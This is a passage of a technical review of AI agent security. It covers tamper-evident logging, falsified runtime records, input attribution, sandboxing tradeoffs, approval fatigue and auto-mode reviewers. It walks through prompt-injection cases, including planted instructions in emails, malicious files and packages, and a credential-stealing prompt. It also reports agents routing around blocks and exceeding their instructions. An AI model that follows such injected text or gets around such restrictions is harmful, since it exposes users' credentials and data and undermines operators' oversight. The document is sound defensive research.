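With all these protections, recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain text. Publication was projected to cost $2.30 per 100,000 events. At one event per second, an attacker who took over the host could still alter up to 100 seconds of unpublished events, and nothing recorded after the takeover would be reliable.

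### Intact, but false or incomplete

A hash chain can reveal changes made to a log after the runtime wrote it, but not whether the log was accurate to begin with. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) added a hash chain to the coding agent aider, then made aider's runtime falsify its log in 28 runs. The runtime left out a model reply in half of the runs and added an invented sentence in the other half, and the chain passed verification every time.

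Ordinary software can also leave gaps in logs. SWE-agent, a research runtime, accepts one tool call per reply. If the model sends more than one, SWE-agent rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single call and records neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, the records were missing calls for this or a similar reason, and nothing in them indicated a gap.

Dai and colleagues' solution is to keep a second record that the runtime doesn't write. A proxy logs everything that passes between the runtime and the model, while the sandbox logs processes and file changes. Software then compares the two records, treating anything missing from the runtime's record as an omission and anything found only there as an invention or alteration.

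The comparison found all 28 falsified runs. In a new set of runs, with rules fixed beforehand, it detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The number of false alarms depends heavily on those rules. In an earlier set, with the exceptions chosen in advance, the checks flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records, mostly because they didn't allow for a final tool result that the runtime never sends back to the model.

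Another experiment used a runtime that gave both the model and the record the same false report that a failing test had passed. The model traffic contained the false report, so it couldn't be used to detect the error, but the test program's exit code in the sandbox's log revealed all 11 cases. This is a good reason to record both what the model received and what the computer did.

None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the runtime. Thirteen had nothing of the kind, and the other three had an append-only log that the runtime itself wrote.

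Even an independent record is useful only if every relevant action has to pass through it. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, considers a firm that claims a person approves every external email its agent sends. The mail gateway's log can show which emails were sent, and the server that grants permissions can show which ones a person approved. One unapproved email disproves the claim, but to support the claim, the firm needs evidence that the gateway's log covers every email. If a required record is missing, the claim may be impossible to decide.

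Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to allow automatic logging of events, starting on 2 December 2027 for some uses and 2 August 2028 for others. Zhao notes that the article doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim.

### Trusted time

A hash chain establishes the order of log entries but not their times. Li and colleagues found that Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI accepted a false time returned by a tool in 15 of 15 runs. The agents had rejected a false date in a note because they checked it against the system clock, which an agent without a shell may be unable to do.

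The false time affected the agents' decisions, but the transcripts' timestamps still followed the system clock. The runtime should use the system clock for agents' decisions too, by supplying the time through a channel that tool output can't override and checking deadlines itself. The agents must not have permission to change the clock.

An outside timestamp protects against an operator who sets the clock back. The operator sends a hash of the record to a timestamping service, which signs the hash and the current time together. This proves that the record existed by then, but not that the event happened at the time recorded. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that others must still trust the operator if the operator runs the log alone.

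### Tracing an action to the input behind it

AgentLoupe can link an outside connection to one model call, but that call's input may contain the user's request, a README and 20 tool results. Li and colleagues say that identifying which part of the input caused the connection is an open problem.

One approach tracks where each argument of a tool call came from. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) gives a reviewing model the user's request, the proposed action, and the tool that supplied each argument, with an excerpt from that tool's output. Because an agent may follow an instruction in an email and attribute the resulting argument to the user, Agent-Sentry also shows the reviewer sources that the agent read but didn't credit.

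*The Why Behind the Action* (2026) scores how strongly each part of an agent's history contributed to an action. In one of its case studies, an email told an agent to ignore its instructions and send a user's address data to a stranger. The method first identified the tool result that contained the email, then the sentence with the planted instruction. That sentence was unusually easy to recognize, so the case is little evidence that the method can find subtler influences, such as a false account number in an ordinary invoice.

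An investigator could also test a suspected input by removing it and running the step again. Because a model's output can vary, they would have to repeat this many times. If two inputs were each enough to cause the action, removing only one might not prevent it.

Language models can help investigators read long records, but they judge their own evidence poorly. The three models that Dai and colleagues tested identified the fault behind a coding task in 74% to 91% of runs when given the runtime's record, but in at most 17% when given only the final code. However, they overstated the share of their evidence that came from sources other than the agent's own words, by 18 to 55 percentage points. The model that best distinguished altered records from unaltered ones flagged 49% of the altered records. Another flagged 85% of them, but also 42% of the unaltered records.

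### The privacy cost of complete logs

A complete log gathers a user's private information in one place. Pirch and colleagues note that an agent's intermediate messages can contain sensitive data missing from the final answer. In all 15 of Li and colleagues' test runs, fetched content remained in the transcript after the task ended. AgentSight and AgentLoupe also copy decrypted traffic, which makes their own storage a target for attackers.

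Encryption can limit who reads the log. Agent Flight Recorder encrypts each event's content with a separate key and stores it apart from the event's hash. An auditor who needs three events out of a thousand can receive three keys and confirm that the decrypted text matches the published hashes. But if a court orders the operator to hand over the key for a whole batch, whoever receives it can read every event in the batch.

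Deletion is harder, because removing an entry would break the chain. *aiAuthZ* erases the encrypted content after a set period but keeps the entry's hash and the decision it recorded, so the chain still verifies. The remaining information can still be sensitive, since it may show that an agent contacted a particular clinic on a particular day. A plain hash of something predictable, such as a phone number, is also weak protection, because anyone can hash every possible number and look for a match.

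## How isolation, capability and observability trade off

An operator who keeps complete logs still has to decide how much an agent may do, and a setting that prevents damage can also prevent the work. Comparing settings requires a measure for each goal:

- *Isolation* concerns what the agent can reach, such as files, accounts and servers, and what it can do to them. Counting reachable items is a poor measure because a bank account would count the same as a temporary file. Researchers usually run a fixed set of attacks and report how many succeed.
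- *Capability* is the share of a set of tasks that the agent completes, ideally reported with the cost.
- *Observability* is the share of the agent's effects that the operator can see and explain. Suppose a run has 100 effects, such as file changes and network connections. If reliable records cover 90 of them and the operator can trace 60 to a particular model call, the operator can see 90% and explain 60%.

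The observability figure is available only in tests, because in real work nobody knows how many effects the records missed.

### One repair in four settings

Suppose a web application's tests fail because of a faulty dependency. An agent has to correct the dependency file, download a newer package, run the tests and deploy the fix. An attacker has tampered with the newer package, and its installation script looks for credentials and tries to send them to an outside server.

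| Setting | What succeeds | Damage still possible | What the operator can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's own computer, with approval prompts | The whole task, if the user approves each step | Anything the user's account can do, once the user approves the installation | Tool calls and approvals; also processes, if the computer runs security software |
| Container with an egress allowlist | The whole task | Misuse of the deployment token; data theft through an allowed site | Network destinations, and processes through the shared kernel |
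| Virtual machine without a network | The edit, and tests that don't need the new package | Harmful code in the changes the agent hands over | The changed files, but little of what happened inside |
| Sandbox with a credential broker | The whole task | A harmful deployment during the session | Every request that used the credential |

Claude Code originally requested approval for every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. A user installing a package would see a prompt to run `npm install`, which looks routine but doesn't show what the package's script will do.

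The container blocks the attacker's server, but an attacker can also receive stolen data through an allowed site. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes such a case in Claude Cowork, its assistant for office work. A malicious file contained hidden instructions and the attacker's key for Anthropic's service. The agent uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account through Anthropic's address, which the allowlist had to permit. Anthropic now uses a proxy that accepts only requests with the session's token. In the repair task, the script could similarly publish the project's code to the package registry under the attacker's account.

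In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar repair using Claude Code's network controls instead of a virtual machine. With the network open, the attack always succeeded and the agent passed 96% of the checks on its legitimate work. Restricting the network stopped every attack but lowered the agent's pass rate to 76%. The agent could still fix the code, but it couldn't download the package. An operator could recover some of this loss by copying approved packages into the sandbox beforehand and having a person deploy the fix.

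With a broker, the script can't steal the token, but it could still request a deployment. If the token only permits deployment to a test environment, the broker is probably the best of the four settings for this task, because the agent can do nearly everything and the operator gets a record of each use of the token.

### What restrictions cost

Zhu and colleagues ran six coding agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot, Qwen Code and gptme) on 23 tasks that contained planted attacks. All six agents used the same model, GLM-5.2. The researchers compared results with each security setting off and on, using automatic checks to measure how much of the legitimate work and how much of the attack succeeded.

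| Setting | Work checks passed, off | On | Attack checks passed, off | On |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | 90.9% | 66.4% | 57.1% | 0.8% |
| Read-only mode | 69.8% | 35.8% | 8.3% | 0.8% |
| List of allowed commands | 99.2% | 97.7% | 98.1% | 50.0% |
| List of forbidden commands | 94.6% | 99.8% | 41.7% | 1.3% |
| Limits on file paths | 81.6% | 81.9% | 95.0% | 46.9% |
| Limits on external tools | 73.3% | 73.9% | 82.2% | 54.2% |
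| Distrust of project settings | 100.0% | 80.0% | 75.3% | 40.3% |
| Injection filter (gptme only) | 85.0% | 83.1% | 26.7% | 23.3% |

The settings can't be ranked from these rows, because each was tested on its own two to four tasks. Network isolation seems to hurt performance so much largely because its tasks required a network. It caused agents to fail 162 more checks, 161 of which involved a required connection. Forbidding certain commands improved the agents' work because one attack had tricked them into copying a signing key into a report, which made the report invalid.

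Some averages also hide large differences between products. Limits on file paths stopped every attack in Codex CLI and gptme but almost none in Claude Code and Qwen Code. The loss from distrusting project settings came entirely from Gemini CLI, which would not start.

In one run with a list of allowed commands, Qwen Code blocked a malicious checker, but the agent then ran it through Python, which was on the list. In another run, the agent completed the task without the checker.

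Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured the drawbacks of restrictions but not their effect on security. The researchers work at Accomplish AI, which funded the study. They tested 12 models, each with a particular runtime, on 89 Terminal-Bench tasks. Their strictest policy removed administrator rights, made most of the file system read-only and allowed connections to about 205 domains.

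Every agent completed fewer tasks under this policy and cost more to run. The drop in success ranged from 7.1 percentage points with Grok 4.5 to 18.3 points with Claude Sonnet 5. However, Grok 4.5 also had the largest cost increase, at 167%. GPT-5.6 Luna had the smallest, at 16%, but its success fell by 18 points.

Seven of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks were impossible under the strictest policy. On the other 82, removing administrator rights lowered the average success rate from 72.5% to 66.9%, and the remaining restrictions lowered it further to 65.1%. Losing administrator rights might matter less in ordinary company work, since Terminal-Bench normally gives agents free control of their containers.

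The agents rarely gave up. Most of the additional failures were timeouts or wrong solutions, and many agents spent a lot of effort on workarounds, such as building blocked tools from source code. On one task, GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate barely changed, but its median cost nearly tripled. The agents discovered the restrictions only when an action failed, so a runtime that describes its restrictions to the model in advance, as Codex does, might avoid some of this effort.

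An operator can predict much of the loss by testing known solutions under the new policy before running any agents. Success fell by 2 points on the 50 tasks whose standard solution still worked and by 15.8 points on the 32 that needed a different solution.

### Four assistants under attack

Pirch and colleagues chose four assistants with different priorities: OpenClaw for broad function, IronClaw for security, Nanobot for minimal code, and NemoClaw for its protective wrapper around an existing agent. They first looked for nine kinds of operating-system protection and found that coverage was patchy. IronClaw ran some tools in WebAssembly sandboxes and limited which addresses they could contact, while NemoClaw confined the whole agent and filtered its network traffic. Most of the assistants kept logs in ordinary files that a malicious add-on could overwrite.

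The researchers then tried 16 attacks, each delivered through a malicious skill or by a person who could message the assistant. They gave each attack up to three attempts and used a monitor in the host's kernel to detect whether it had worked. All 16 succeeded against OpenClaw, 11 against NemoClaw, and seven each against IronClaw and Nanobot.

NemoClaw's results show the limits of an outer boundary. Its wrapper stopped four of the five attacks in the sandboxing category, which included stealing credentials and changing the agent's code, but none of the five that crossed between users or tools inside the boundary. All four assistants leaked one user's data to another and sent unauthorized messages.

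IronClaw's lower total reflects both better protection and four attacks that did not apply to it, partly because it has fewer features. Pirch and colleagues didn't measure how well the assistants performed ordinary work, so their study can't show how much the protections interfere with it. They repeated the attacks on IronClaw with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5, and most still worked, sometimes after a change in wording.

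### Approval prompts and fatigue

Approval prompts preserve the agent's access but work only if a person keeps paying enough attention to notice dangerous requests. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of Claude Code's prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97% and reports that 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypassed prompts altogether.

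A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most commands are harmless. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is stronger evidence of carelessness. Partway through a coding session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than real users, but the decline over a session is consistent with habituation.

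Sandboxing reduces permission prompts because it lets the agent run commands freely within limits the user sets in advance. Anthropic reports that its sandbox cut these prompts by 84%. Anthropic also found that experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but interrupted the agent more often. These users seem to have replaced step-by-step approval with general supervision.

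Claude Code's auto mode replaces most prompts with a model that decides whether to block an action:

1. Fixed rules allow actions such as reading files and editing files inside the project.
2. For other actions, a model makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block if in doubt.
3. If it flags the action, the model considers the same evidence again with more reasoning.
4. If the final decision is to block, the agent looks for a safer method. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the runtime returns to manual approval.

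In Anthropic's tests, this process blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorized by the user. For example, asking an agent to clean up a pull request doesn't authorize it to overwrite the repository's history.

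Auto mode did better on the clearly dangerous commands from the experiment with paid testers, blocking 89% of them. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode, and the two groups may have done different work.

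All of these figures on prompts and auto mode come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in longer uninterrupted sessions. Zhu and colleagues provide independent evidence on automatic review, but not on human approval. Across six products, attacks passed 95.6% of the checks for attack success when the runtime approved everything and 29.2% when a separate model reviewed permission requests. Review also lowered the share of work checks passed from 95.4% to 77.1%.

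The same reviewer had very different effects across products. Under review, attacks passed none of their checks in Qwen Code and 81.7% in Codex CLI. This may be because the products submit different actions for approval, and a reviewer can't block an action that the runtime never sends to it.

### Where the goals conflict

Strong isolation can keep out an organization's monitoring software. Companies that used Claude Cowork found that their security software could detect its virtual machine but could not inspect activity inside it. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterward, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring. A recorder inside the virtual machine could report more, but an agent that gained control of the machine might disable the recorder.

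Detailed logs accumulate secrets, and they can also store malicious prompts that an agent may later read. After Anthropic's staff discussed a malicious prompt in an internal Slack channel, someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. They added a unique marker to the discussion so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt. A team that uses agents to search its logs should treat the logged text as untrusted.

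Giving a monitor more information can make its decisions worse. Auto mode's reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not tool results or the agent's explanations. Adding these made it worse at catching actions that exceeded the user's instructions, perhaps because the agent's explanations were persuasive. But without them, if an agent asks to delete a job that the user never named, the reviewer can't determine whether the agent found the job's name in a search or made it up.

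Some designs improve both isolation and observability. A credential broker, for example, restricts what an agent can do with a token and records each use. Recording only the time, destination, operation and result would reveal most misuse without storing every message.

A boundary can also produce useful evidence when it blocks an action. Under Davidovich and colleagues' strictest policy, about a third of the runs with complete records included at least one blocked action. Runs with at least one network block averaged 10.5 of them. Repeated blocks are worth investigating because they might mean that an agent lacks a permission it needs or that an attacker is directing it.

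The location of the agent loop also matters. Claude Cowork originally ran the loop inside its virtual machine, so the whole product was unusable if the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the loop outside but left code execution inside. The agent can now help the user diagnose a failed virtual machine, and the virtual machine still restricts the code the agent runs.

### How far to rely on the model's judgment

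Pirch and colleagues want security to hold regardless of what the model outputs. Li and colleagues want the same, and observe that agent developers have instead treated the model as a cooperative component.

Anthropic relies on both boundaries and model judgment. It argues that model-based defenses can't stand alone because they will sometimes fail, but it uses them where stronger boundaries are unavailable. But since August 2026, auto mode has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans, while the sandbox remains optional. Users who keep these defaults therefore get most of their protection from models.

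Good evidence shows that recent models resist many attacks. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 prompt-injection scenarios, each repeated ten times. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, and 0.09% succeeded without it. Because so few attacks succeeded without auto mode, the test provides more evidence about the models than about auto mode. In the same test, 5.83% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's automatic review and 19.03% without it, though OpenAI has since updated the reviewer.

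On another benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5% to 6% of the time when attackers could adapt over 100 attempts.

Resistance to injected text also doesn't help when an attacker deceives the user. In an exercise at Anthropic, a researcher persuaded an employee to paste in a prompt that looked like routine work but included a step that sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude carried out this step in 24 of 25 runs because the instruction appeared to come from the user. A sandbox that blocked access to the credential file or the outside server would have prevented the theft even if Claude had followed the instruction.

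But a sandbox alone isn't enough for the repair task, which requires permission to deploy. It makes sense to use boundaries to remove access the task doesn't need and have a reviewer judge the remaining actions. A reviewer that misses 17% of unauthorized actions is good enough for changes that are easy to reverse, but not for changes to a production database. Anthropic recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

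People may also review more carefully when they have fewer decisions to make. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections probably reflected preferences about the work rather than safety concerns, but they show that users don't approve everything automatically. In the repair task, the best point for a human decision is therefore the final deployment, when the reviewer can see the proposed changes and test results.
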